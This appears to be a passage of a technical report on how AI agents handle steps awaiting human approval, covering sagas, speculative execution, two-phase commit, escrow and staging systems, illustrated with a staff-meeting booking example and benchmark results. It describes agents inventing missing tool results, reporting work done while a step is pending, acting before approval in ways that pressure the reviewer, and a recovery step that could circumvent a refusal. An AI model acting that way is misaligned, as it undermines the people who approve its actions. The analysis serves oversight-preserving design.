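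*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use waiting time well. It gave 19 models two or three separate tasks at once and delayed the results of their tool calls. A good agent would start a call for one task, switch to another and come back when the result arrived. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 96.2 out of 100 for choosing the right tools, but it completed every task correctly in only 38.1% of the 712 cases. Weaker models often continued with the same task before the result was back and invented the missing values. An agent that did this while awaiting approval might book coaches to a venue it had only assumed. The test was easier than the staff meeting in one respect, because the tasks were given separately, whereas the meeting agent has to find the independent steps within one plan.

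The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to comparing an agent that continues with one that waits. In each of 200 tasks, a main agent hands parts of the work to subagents. It either keeps working and receives their results one at a time, or receives all the results together after every subagent has finished. The nine agents tested succeeded in 26.0% of runs on average when they kept working and 29.7% when the results came together. Every agent did worse when it kept working, by one to six percentage points, and eight of the nine also used more tokens.

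Zeng and colleagues also scored whether the agents responded to each important result by changing what it affected, keeping what was still valid, avoiding forbidden actions and repeating the necessary checks. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1 out of 100. A program with a prepared solution scored at least 96, so the tasks were solvable. The average was only 12.2 when a subagent failed or declined its part, the closest match to a refusal. The agent then has to replace the failed part and leave the rest alone. Some of these low scores come from agents that finished before the result arrived, which could happen with approvals too. An agent might complete the independent steps, report that the job is done and never sign the contract. The software can prevent this by not letting a run end while a step is pending.

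Telling an agent to rebuild its plan helps only a little. Instructing three of the agents to rebuild the rest of their plan after every result raised their scores by 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased their model calls by 7.5% to 10.2%. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the agents may not have followed the instruction, or the new plans may have been no better.

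The models in these benchmarks are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in December 2026, and those in *AsyncTool* date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. The results are still a reason not to let a model decide alone, from the text of its plan, which steps are safe to run.

### Treat unknown dependencies as real

A missing arrow in the graph lets a step run too early, while an unnecessary arrow makes a step wait for nothing, which Wei counts as a loss of time but not of correctness. Graph Harness can catch some missing arrows because it checks each step's output and would detect an analysis that lacked one of its source files. But this check would probably not catch the missing arrow in the speaker example. The booking would go through with a valid date and price, and the budget would fail only after the manager refused.

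An agent should treat a step as dependent unless someone has established that it is independent. Developers can list the resources each tool uses, such as a budget, a date or a customer record, and have the software link any two steps that use the same one. The model can also add dependencies, but it should not be able to remove them. If it correctly adds one that the developer missed, the agent avoids a mistake, and if it adds one that doesn't exist, a step waits longer than necessary.

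While it waits, the agent can still make read-only calls because these have no side effects, even if it is unsure whether it will need the results. Pan and Hou class each tool as one that reads data, writes data, or commits an action that is irreversible or reaches beyond the caller's own area. In their system, 45 of the 85 tools only read data.

Even so, another customer may hire the speaker while the booking is on hold. An unnecessary dependency can also create a deadlock, for example if the software makes the programme wait for the contract and the manager wants to see the programme before signing. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for groups of agents, checks before an agent starts to wait that whoever has to answer doesn't first need the work that would be on hold. A supervisor can also revise a dependency that no longer applies.

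Under the cautious rule, the staff-meeting agent drafts the programme on Monday, asks the speaker for her fee and free dates, and collects quotes from other venues. It doesn't book the speaker. If the manager refuses on Thursday, the agent can propose the 19,500-euro venue the same day and point out that 1,100 euros remain for a speaker.

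## Carry on as if approved and undo the work after a refusal

A bolder agent would assume that the finance manager will sign, and on Monday it would book the coaches, engage the speaker and send the invitations. If the manager refused on Thursday, it would cancel whatever it could. Reviewers approve most requests, so this agent would usually finish earlier than one that waits. The standard method for undoing work after a wrong assumption comes from 1980s database research.

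### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the problem Gray had seen with locks and long tasks. It proposes the saga, a sequence of short transactions that each commit as soon as they finish, so other people's transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions run to amend the work of those that did.

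Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, gave this guarantee a formal definition. A saga consists of transactions T1 to Tn, and each of them except the last has a compensation, C1 to Cn−1. A saga that succeeds runs as

T1, T2, …, Tn

and a saga that gives up after its *j*-th transaction runs as

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The compensations run in reverse order, so the system undoes a later step before the earlier one it may depend on. The last transaction has no compensation because the whole saga commits when it does. A compensation may begin only if the transaction it undoes has committed and the saga has aborted. The formal model then requires the compensation to succeed, although real cancellations sometimes fail.

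A compensation reverses a step's effect but need not restore the earlier state. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, using a shop's stock, and the same applies to coaches. Suppose a company has five coaches free. The agent books two and another customer books one, which leaves two. If the agent then cancels, the company must add two back, which makes four, rather than reset the number to five, because the other customer still has one coach booked.

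Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system retries the failed step and continues, which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, calls the continuation principle. After a refusal, the agent can go forward by proposing another venue, since asking the manager the same question again makes little sense. Stonebraker and colleagues recommend that developers attach such alternatives to each step in advance, and an instruction to back out if the alternatives run out. They estimate from experience that error handling takes up 90% of a business application's code.

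Sagas give up isolation, so others can see their unfinished work. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* lists the errors this can cause, including dirty reads, in which someone relies on data that an unfinished saga has changed. For example, a colleague might see the staff meeting in the shared calendar and move a client visit to make room for it. If the agent later deleted the meeting, the visit would not move back. One remedy is a semantic lock, a visible mark that a saga is still using a record, such as the word "provisional" in the calendar entry. Another is to read a value again just before changing it, in case someone else has changed it.

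In a sequential saga, as Chrysanthis and Ramamritham define it, each transaction can begin only after the previous one has committed, so the coaches would have to wait for the contract. To carry on while approval is pending, the agent has to run the coaches and the contract as parallel parts of one saga, which the model permits. If approval is refused, the contract step counts as failed, and the agent compensates for everything it did in parallel.

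Stonebraker and colleagues advise against carrying on and undoing the work later. They would split a workflow into three wherever it waits for a user, with separate workflows for the work before the wait, the wait itself and the work after it. The system then never has to undo work across the wait. They were worried about undoing a few minutes of work, and an approval can take days, so an agent that carried on could have much more to undo.

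### The point of no return

Microsoft sorts the steps of a saga into three kinds. A compensatable step is one that another step can undo. Once the pivot step succeeds, the task can no longer be undone and has to continue to the end. A retriable step comes after the pivot, and the system can repeat it safely until it succeeds.

An approval belongs at or before the pivot. If the manager refuses before the pivot, the agent can compensate for the earlier steps and stop. After the pivot, the agent can reach a consistent result only by finishing, so it can no longer act on a refusal. Microsoft similarly advises developers to place irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded.

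If the venue does not let customers cancel a signed contract, the staff meeting divides as follows.

| Step | How the agent can undo it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on the venue | Release it for free | Compensatable |
| Programme | Delete the draft | Compensatable |
| Coaches | Cancel for 180 euros | Compensatable |
| Speaker | Cancel for free, but only for 24 hours | Compensatable until Tuesday |
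| Venue contract | It can't | Pivot |
| Invitations | It can only send a correction | Retriable, if nobody receives two |

The invitations therefore go after the contract. If the mail server fails at that point, the agent can retry until every message has gone out, and it never has to recall one. The agent could book the coaches before the answer and risk 180 euros, or wait and risk finding that none are free.

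The speaker is harder to place because the agent can undo her booking for free on Monday but not from Tuesday. A step that looked safely compensatable then becomes a second pivot while the first still awaits approval. If the agent waits to book her until after the contract, she may be busy, and repeating the request won't help. The agent could treat that step as retriable only if it had a list of several acceptable speakers.

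Stonebraker and colleagues are stricter about irreversible steps and allow only one per workflow, at the end. Under their rule, the contract and the invitations would each end a separate workflow.

### Agent systems that compensate

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) builds sagas into a system in which several language-model agents plan and carry out a task together. In its main example, a traveller going from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back needs five bookings: a flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. If the hotel in Cologne is full, a plain saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out, in that order. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, uses that record to work out which ones to cancel, and replans only the affected part of the trip.

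The traveller approves the plan before SagaLLM books anything, and the revised plan before it books again. The system therefore compensates for failed bookings and never works ahead of a person's answer. But it saves what an agent would need after a refusal, including booking references, cancellation deadlines and the reasons for each choice.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four of the eleven planning problems in REALM-Bench and compared it with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1, each working alone. In one problem, a driver called Pat collects wedding guests at an airport, and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times around the airport. SagaLLM adds the time already driven to three times the time remaining. If Pat is 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive, the trip takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but left the driving time unchanged. DeepSeek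 R1 sent Pat to the airport at 1 p.m., although Pat had been there since 12:40. Of the four models, only o1 found a workable schedule, but Chang and Geng considered it too coarse.

The tests are weak evidence for compensation because they describe individual schedules without giving success rates, and none of the four problems involves cancelling a booking with an outside company. They do support keeping a record of completed actions outside the model, since an agent that forgot its coach booking after a refusal would never cancel it.

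Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move most of the recovery out of the model and into the software around it:

1. The software logs every tool call before it runs, and then logs whether it completed or failed.
2. If a call fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, and otherwise asks a model for an alternative call.
3. If that fails too, the software uses the log to reconstruct the order of the completed calls, and reverses it.
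4. For each completed call, it finds the compensating tool, takes the necessary inputs (such as a booking reference) from the log, and runs it.
5. It adds a summary to the model's context, and the agent continues from there.

Developers can list which tool undoes which, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. If they haven't, RAC uses a model to find a match. If it finds no way to undo a call, it treats the call as having no side effects. No tool can unsend an email, so RAC would wrongly treat all 40 invitations as harmless and skip them.

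RAC responds to errors, so a developer who wanted it to respond to refusals would have to report each refusal as a failure. The developer would also have to switch off the second step, in which RAC looks for another way to do the same thing. That step is sensible when a server is down, but after a refusal it would circumvent the reviewer.

Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows a simpler version, in which the developer gives a tool a "revert" function as well as its normal one. The agent in the example proposes a document for a company's knowledge base, and the run pauses until a person approves it. The software then saves the document and keeps its identifier. If the document turns out to be wrong, the person can request a rollback, and the revert function uses the identifier to delete it. In this example the agent acts only after approval, and the revert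 function is there in case the reviewer has a change of mind. An agent that saves first and asks later could use the same function, but colleagues could find the document in a search a few seconds after it was saved and rely on it before anyone had approved it.

### How well compensation worked in tests

Perera and colleagues compared four agents, all using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash: an agent built with LangGraph, the same agent with instructions for recovering from failures, SagaLLM, and the LangGraph agent with RAC. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to make it run, so its scores are for the repaired version. The customer-service tasks came from τ²-bench, where an agent also succeeds if it hands the customer to a person and leaves no side effects. The last three problems were new and included failures that the task description did not mention.

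| Test | Agent alone | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, success | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail, success | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom, success | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |
| Telecom, task completed | 1% | Not reported | 2% | 99% |
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
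| Third of three flights fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC did best or nearly best in every test, but its advantage depended on the task. On five unmodified REALM-Bench problems, where the possible failures are stated in advance, the agent succeeded in every run without RAC or SagaLLM. On one of these problems, SagaLLM used about 250,000 tokens, compared with 11,000 for the agent on its own.

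The flight problem is the closest to a refusal. The agent books flights for three people one at a time, the booking system always rejects the third, and the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, with an average of 15 compensations when two cancellations would have been enough. Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and all four agents failed all three runs. The researchers attribute these failures to hallucinations. They report no run of this problem in which a developer had listed the compensations by hand, so the fault may lie in the model's choice of compensations rather than in the log. With three runs per agent, the ranking of the agents is uncertain.

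An agent that undoes its own work can fall into a long loop of replanning and undoing, as SagaLLM did in one additional test. Perera and colleagues removed its limits on tokens and planning rounds and gave it the problem with permanently broken machines. It made ten new plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, and used five million tokens before it gave up. In a simulation this wastes only computing power, but a staff-meeting agent in the same loop would pay 180 euros each time it cancelled the coaches. The software should therefore cap the number of compensations and call a person when the cap is reached.

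### Running ahead in a copy

Work is much easier to undo if it has never left an isolated copy. Speculative execution means running later steps on a guess about an earlier outcome, and processors have long done this with instructions they may turn out not to need. For an approval, it would work like this:

1. When the agent sends its request, the software copies the agent's workspace.
2. The agent assumes the answer "approved" and runs the later steps in the copy.
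3. When the answer arrives, the software checks whether it matches the guess and whether the real workspace is still in the state from which the copy started.
4. If both match, the software adopts the copy. Otherwise it deletes the copy, and the agent does the steps again from the real state.

Both checks are necessary. Suppose the agent uses the copy to work out a timetable for a meeting that starts at nine. If the manager approves the venue from ten o'clock, the agent's guess was wrong. Even if the manager approves the request unchanged, the timetable may still be wrong if a colleague has meanwhile edited the guest list.

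Three recent systems use parts of this procedure to make agents faster. They predict what a tool will return or what a model will do next, and none has been tested on predicting whether a person will approve a step.

In the system that Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, describe, a fast model guesses the result of a slow call and launches the call that would come next. If the guess leads to the right next call, that call is already running when the real result arrives. For a long task, the expected running time as a share of the normal time is

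1 − [*p* / (1 + *p*)] × [*α* / (*α* + *β*)]

where *p* is the chance that the guess leads to the right next call, *α* is the speed of the guessing model and *β* is the speed of the real calls. If every guess is right and takes no time, the result is one half. The saving can't exceed 50% because the method looks only one step ahead, so at best it overlaps the calls in pairs. In tests on chess, online shopping and web searches, Ye and colleagues reached up to 55% accuracy and saved up to 20% of the time.

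Their theory treats a human reply as another slow call. The shopping test comes closest to this, because the fast model predicts what a customer wants and checks, for example, whether an item can be returned. A wrong prediction there wastes one lookup. Ye and colleagues restrict guessing to actions that the system can reverse, but they count refundable purchases as reversible, so their rule would allow an agent to book the coaches early.

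Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, are stricter and exclude any effect that the software can't contain in a copy. Their system runs likely commands early in separate copies of the agent's file system. It keeps a result only if the agent then issues exactly that command and the files haven't changed since the copy was made. It also predicts the output of slow commands so the model can continue while they run.

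Chen and colleagues replayed recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with nine combinations of model and agent software. AOSpec shortened the runs by 11.8% on average when the model wrote slowly and by 32.5% when it wrote fast. The best competing method shortened them by 4.3% and 12.2%. The slowest runs gained the most. At a middle writing speed, AOSpec cut the 99th-percentile run time from 7,780 to 4,449 seconds. Replaying runs makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how a live agent would behave.

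Guesses became much less reliable the further ahead they went. The system predicted the next action correctly 20.9% of the time, a chain of three 2.4% and a chain of five 1.2%. AOSpec guesses a single slow command further ahead, without predicting the steps before it, and checks whether the files have changed in between.

The third system, SpecAgent, includes something close to an approval gate, with a model as the reviewer. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that works on a task and makes read-only calls freely, but has to stop before the first action that would change anything, such as a refund. A large model then reviews the steps so far, keeps those before the first mistake and corrects the mistaken step. If it finds no mistake, the refund goes ahead.

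On τ²-bench's airline tasks, SpecAgent succeeded in 86.0% of runs, the same as the large model alone, and took 126 seconds on average instead of 305. The small model alone succeeded in 80.0%. On harder business workflows, SpecAgent's success rate was 10.5%, compared with 15.2% for the large model and 6.8% for the small one. Wang and colleagues also ran Ye and colleagues' published program, adapted to the benchmark, on the airline tasks. It succeeded in 72.0% of runs and took 666 seconds, so it was less successful and slower than the large model alone. Ye and colleagues designed their method to leave results unchanged, but this test suggests that a working program may change them.

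### What carries over to approvals

An agent waiting for approval can guess the outcome more reliably than these systems can. Users approved 97% of single actions in Anthropic's coding agent, while Ye and colleagues' system guessed correctly at most 55% of the time. But users rejected 39% of whole plans. If an agent presumed approval of three such plans in a row, and the decisions were independent, it would be right about all three only about 23% of the time (0.61^3). It should therefore not presume approval of a request that depends on another presumed approval. An edited approval also counts as a wrong guess if the edit changes anything the later steps used.

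SpecAgent's results support keeping whatever remains valid after such an edit. When Wang and colleagues made the reviewing model accept only the exact step it would have taken itself, success on the retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5%. AOSpec's rule would be stricter still for an approval that takes days, because any change to the files invalidates the copies, and something nearly always changes over three days. A looser check would compare only the values each step read, which the software would have to log.

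The savings carry over less well to approvals. These systems overlap many calls that each take seconds or minutes, but an approval is a single long wait, and a fast agent may run out of work before it ends. Working on a copy therefore helps most when the remaining work is slow, such as running a large test suite or a long data analysis. Since copies are easy to make, the agent could also prepare for more than one answer. For example, it could work out one timetable for this venue and another for the next best, then keep whichever fits the manager's decision.

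Acting before approval can also change the approver's decision, and no technical check prevents this. A manager who learns that the agent has already booked coaches may give a different answer, whereas a web search returns the same results whether or not the agent has guessed them.

### What the manager's refusal would cost

Suppose that on Monday the agent assumes the manager will approve the venue, so it books the coaches, engages the speaker and sends the invitations. On Thursday the manager refuses the venue, and the agent undoes these steps in reverse order. It sends a correction to the 40 guests, some of whom have already bought train tickets. It can no longer cancel the speaker for free, so her fee is lost unless she can come on the new date. It pays 180 euros to cancel the coaches.

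If the company then finds another venue and coaches at the same prices and the speaker is available, the cancellation fee alone puts the meeting 80 euros over budget. If it also has to hire a new speaker for the same fee, the total is 24,080 euros, which is 2,580 over budget. If the manager had agreed, the company would have given its guests three more days' notice and been more certain of getting the coaches and the speaker.

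An agent that followed the order of a saga would have waited for the signature before sending the invitations. It would also have held off on the speaker, because it couldn't count on an answer within a day. A refusal would then have cost 180 euros, and nobody would have been misled.

### Pressure on the reviewer

Even a 180-euro fee can change the manager's decision. Suppose the manager knows of another venue that would be worth 150 euros more to the company, after allowing for its price. Refusing the agent's venue on Monday would gain the company that 150 euros. Once the agent has booked the coaches, refusing costs 180 euros, so the company is 30 euros better off if the manager approves the agent's venue. A rational manager has to count the fee because, unlike money already spent, it falls due only after a refusal.

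Acting on a presumed yes can therefore defeat the purpose of the approval. The company required approval before the contract so that a person could refuse before there was anything to undo. If the agent has already told 40 people where to go, the manager is deciding whether to undo an arrangement, and will mostly feel pressure to leave it alone. Managers who find that refusals cause trouble may also refuse less often, and the higher approval rate would then make a presumed yes look like a safer guess.

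But this objection applies only to work that makes it harder to refuse. Drafting a programme in the agent's own workspace doesn't presume approval, because the manager can refuse as freely as before and the agent can then delete the draft. The same is true of read-only calls and of anything done in an isolated copy. Wang and colleagues base SpecAgent on a similar distinction. The small model can make any number of mistakes while they are still reversible, and the review comes just before one could become permanent.

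Compensation is a borderline case when it is cheap for the people who would pay for it. The meeting's budget has only 100 euros to spare, so a cancellation fee of 180 euros is not cheap, even though it is only 1% of the venue's price. Free cancellation would be cheap enough while it lasted. If it ended before the manager answered, the agent would have to cancel in time to avoid putting pressure on the manager again.

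A finished package can also influence a reviewer who would lose nothing by refusing it, simply because it looks settled. The agent can reduce this effect by stating in its request what it has already done and what would be lost if the manager refused, and by listing the other venues with their prices. If nothing would be lost, the manager can then see that the choice is still open.

The agent can also ask for permission to take the risk. The manager may need until Thursday to judge an 18,000-euro contract but only a minute to decide whether the company should risk 180 euros to secure the coaches. The company could also set a rule in advance that agents may make bookings during a wait if cancelling them all would cost no more than a set amount. In either case, a person has agreed to the possible loss before the agent books anything. The invitations would still have to wait, because a limit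 on cancellation costs doesn't cover the risk of 40 people travelling to the wrong place.

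## Prepare everything but release nothing before the answer

An agent can also do most of the work during the wait and hold back the results until the finance manager answers. By then it has coaches on hold, the invitations written and the speaker's fee set aside, but the company has paid nothing and no guest has heard anything. Databases have used this approach since the 1970s for transactions that span several machines.

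### Two-phase commit

A bank transfer may involve accounts in two different databases. Either database could fail halfway, and neither should act unless the other does. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes two-phase commit, in which one program, the coordinator, is in charge. The databases, called participants, communicate only with the coordinator. Every party keeps a log on disk, where it survives a crash.

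| Message | From and to | What the sender writes to its log first |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Coordinator to each participant | Nothing |
| Vote | Each participant to the coordinator | "Prepare" before a yes, "abort" before a no |
| Decision | Coordinator to the participants | "Commit" if every vote was yes, otherwise "abort" |
| Acknowledgement | Each participant that received the decision to the coordinator | The decision |

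A participant votes yes only if it has done its part provisionally and can still either finish or undo it. After voting yes, it must wait for the coordinator's decision before doing either. A single no vote aborts the transaction, so a participant that votes no can abort without waiting for the decision. The transaction becomes final when the coordinator's "commit" record reaches the disk, before any participant receives the decision. Once all the acknowledgements are in, the coordinator writes an "end" record and stops tracking the transaction.

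Each party has to write to its log before it sends the message. If a participant voted yes and crashed before recording its vote, it would restart with no record of the vote and abort, even though the other database might already have committed. A successful transaction with *n* participants therefore takes 4*n* messages and 2*n* + 1 log records that must be on disk before the next message goes out. For the bank transfer, that means eight messages and five records.

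### The reviewer votes last

For an approval, the agent's software acts as coordinator and the outside services are the participants. The software asks the manager only after the venue, the coach company and the company's budget system have promised that they can finish, so the manager never reviews a plan that the coach company couldn't have served. The manager's yes is the last vote, and the software saves it with the exact list of approved actions before sending the first order. If the manager refuses, the software releases the services from their promises.

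Gray derived the database transaction from contract law, where parties who distrust each other appoint an escrow officer to coordinate the deal.

Outside a database, however, few services can make such a promise. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary web services, mail servers and file operations have no "prepare" call. A mail server can send a message or not, but it can't promise to send it later if a manager approves.

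People also take much longer to vote than databases, which usually respond within a fraction of a second. A database that has voted yes keeps its records locked until it receives the decision, and it can get stuck if the coordinator fails. If the manager takes three days to answer, nobody else can use the locked records in that time.

### Weaker promises

Agents therefore have to use substitutes. The simplest is a hold like the venue's, which lapses after 48 hours whether or not the manager has answered. This protects the venue from customers who never reply, but the company may lose the booking if the manager is slow to answer.

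Try-confirm-cancel makes the hold part of a service's interface. The "try" call reserves two coaches, "confirm" turns the reservation into a booking, and "cancel" releases them. With a saga, the agent would have booked the coaches outright and paid 180 euros to cancel them. Here the booking isn't final until the agent confirms it, so the coach company has less reason to charge for cancelling. But the company has to offer all three calls, and the developer has to connect them to the agent. In the comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, that took 50 lines of code per tool.

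For money and other quantities, an agent can reserve just the amount it needs. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, starts from a common case in which a customer asks what a large order would cost and whether the goods are in stock. The clerk would like to enter the order, read out the price and wait while the customer thinks, but locking the stock record would stop all other sales. Under the escrow method, the database sets aside only the quantity in the order and leaves the rest available to others.

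To do this safely, the database records the lowest and highest values the total could have, depending on which open transactions commit and which abort. It grants a reservation only if the lowest value would still be acceptable. For the staff meeting, the budget must not fall below zero:

| Event | Lowest possible balance | Highest possible balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 21,500 | 21,500 |
| The agent reserves 18,000 for the venue | 3,500 | 21,500 |
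| The agent reserves 900 for the coaches | 2,600 | 21,500 |
| The agent reserves 2,500 for the speaker | 100 | 21,500 |
| A colleague asks for 150 for flowers, and the system refuses | 100 | 21,500 |
| The manager approves, and the agent spends all three amounts | 100 | 100 |

If the manager refuses instead, all three amounts return to the budget and both figures go back to 21,500. A transaction can also reserve more than it spends. If the agent reserves 19,500 euros in case the manager prefers the more expensive venue, the lowest balance after the coaches is 1,100, so the system rejects the speaker's 2,500. The software now enforces the limit on safe spending worked out earlier for the shared budget.

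O'Neil describes a reservation that the database has saved to disk as, in effect, the first phase of a two-phase commit. The second phase can wait, because others can still use the rest of the budget. The paper works out the details for quantities that people add to or subtract from, such as a budget, but the method can be extended to other kinds of update. The method protects the budget only if all spending goes through the same system, and it can't reserve the speaker's Thursday afternoon, because her diary isn't in the company's database.

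Messages can wait in an outbox. In the usual version, a program saves an outgoing message in the same database transaction as the change it announces, and a second program sends it after the commit. An agent can store the 40 invitations in an outbox, each with its recipient, text and idempotency key, and have the second program send them only after the manager approves.

Files are the easiest case because the agent can change a private copy. *A Transaction Mechanism for Engineering Design Databases*, by Kim, Lorie and colleagues, discusses earlier proposals in which an engineer checks a design out of a shared database, works on it privately and checks it back in. Staging for agents follows the same pattern, with a review before the changes go back.

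### The staff meeting, ready for release

Suppose the venue extends its hold to Friday and the coach company grants a free hold until then. On Monday the agent prepares everything and sends the manager one request that covers all four actions.

| Item | While the manager decides | After a yes | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Ask for her fee and free dates, and reserve 2,500 euros | 1. Engage her | Return the money to the budget |
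| Venue | Keep the hold | 2. Sign the contract | Release the hold |
| Coaches | Place a hold | 3. Confirm the booking | Release the hold |
| Invitations | Write them and store them in the outbox | 4. Send them | Delete them |

The manager says yes on Thursday. The agent tries to book the speaker first because she is the only one who hasn't promised anything. If she has taken another job, the agent finds out before the company commits to the venue, and the manager can reconsider. If she accepts but the venue then withdraws, the agent can still cancel her booking for free within 24 hours.

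The coaches come after the contract because confirming them exposes the company to the 180-euro fee, and the hold means they will probably still be available. The invitations go last because the agent can't recall them, and by then the venue is certain. No ordering completely removes the risk that a step will fail after earlier ones have succeeded.

A refusal would have cost nothing, whereas it would have cost 180 euros if the agent had booked the coaches early. But because the agent waited, the guests hear about the meeting three days later than if it had invited them on Monday, and the speaker may accept another offer in the meantime.

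### Holding back what cannot be undone

Atomix, the research prototype by Mohammadi and colleagues, sits between an agent and its tools and separates running a tool from making its effects final. A developer first writes a short adapter for each tool, which states what the tool touches and what kind of effect it has. A transaction then goes through four stages:

1. Execute. The agent calls its tools. Reversible actions run immediately. Atomix holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, and tells the agent that they are in a queue.
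2. Seal. The software closes the transaction, and the agent can't add anything to it.
3. Frontier check. Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished.
4. Settle. On commit, Atomix sends the emails and accepts the reversible actions as final. On abort, it discards the emails and compensates for the reversible actions.

The third stage keeps agents from acting on information that another agent is about to change. Each piece of work gets a number, called an epoch, and later work gets a higher one. If *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that transaction *T* has read or changed, and *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among those reads and changes, *T* may commit only if

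frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

where frontier(*r*) rises to a given epoch only after every transaction with a lower one has finished with resource *r*. Atomix also checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction and tries again with the new values.

Under this rule, if one agent waits three days for a manager's answer about a shared budget, every later transaction that uses the budget has to wait too. The experiments didn't cover this case. The escrow method avoids the delay by reserving only part of the budget.

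Another problem is that Atomix carries out reversible actions straight away. In the paper's example, a travel agent's software reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately and holds back only the confirmation email. If the developer had classed the coach booking as reversible, Atomix would book the coaches before the manager had answered. To stage the booking, the developer would have to class it as irreversible. The software could then check for the manager's approval in a test that Atomix lets developers add just before the commit.

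Mohammadi and colleagues tested holding emails with a real mail and web endpoint. They made 500 transactions fail, 100 for each of five reasons, including a veto just before the commit, and counted how many messages got out anyway. In a separate set of 500 transactions meant to succeed, every method delivered all the messages.

| Method | Messages sent in error, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
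| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classed | 300 |

Holding messages back clearly works better here than trying to undo them, but two older methods held them back equally well. Atomix mainly reduces the programming needed, with 17 lines of code per adapter compared with 30 or 50 for the other two. The last row matters more to anyone who relies on Atomix, because its protection depends on a label that a developer can get wrong.

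Atomix's lead was also narrow in a test of recovery from faults. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. It completed 17 tasks without leaving stray effects when using Atomix, 16 with checkpoints, and at most two with any other method. In a combined test with four agents, contested orders and the same fault rate, 65% of Atomix runs were clean, compared with 63% for try-confirm-cancel and 24% for a saga. The gap between Atomix and try-confirm-cancel is too small to be meaningful. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results compare techniques rather than commercial products.

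### Checking the whole run before release

Some mistakes are visible only when someone looks at several actions together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a computer failure. The agent reads log files that contain a password-like key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each action is normal, but the message might reveal the key, even if the summary has changed the key's form.

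Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. File changes go into a private layer, and messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Meanwhile, the software records which results the agent used to produce which others, so it has a trail from the log file through the summary to the message. Before the commit, it checks this trail and everything in the two stores against the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. Formally, a transaction *T* may commit only under three conditions:

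commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C* stands for the intent, permissions and rules at that moment, *E* for the outside actions, *W* for written files and *D* for deleted files. The formula means that the run has passed the check, and the software has not yet released any outside action and can still restore every file. If a person has to approve an action, the approval covers only that action, with that content and destination, for a limited time.

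The main experiment used 45 workflows, built by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on the existing defences stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, noticed five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that Cordon tracks, so the result shows that the mechanism works on such cases. A real company's agents could fail in other ways.

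In a separate test, Cordon undid failed steps in all 15 trials without leaving stray changes, and the task could continue each time. Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, did this in 12 trials at best. Cordon had little effect on the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it on a subset of τ-bench, and 100% both times on a subset of Terminal-Bench.

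The timings are harder to apply to a slow reviewer. Excluding the wait for approval, the average task took about a quarter less time with Cordon, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stopping unsafe runs early. With the wait included, and a policy that approved every request, the average rose from 25.6 seconds without Cordon to 31.4 with it. That implies a wait of about 12 seconds per task, so the experiment didn't test what happens to staged work over several days.

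### One review of every changed file

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, apply staging to an agent that works on a user's computer. They examined 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had seen a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show which files the script will change.

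Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run such a command and then lists what it did:

1. The agent sees the computer's files as usual, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the originals alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted.
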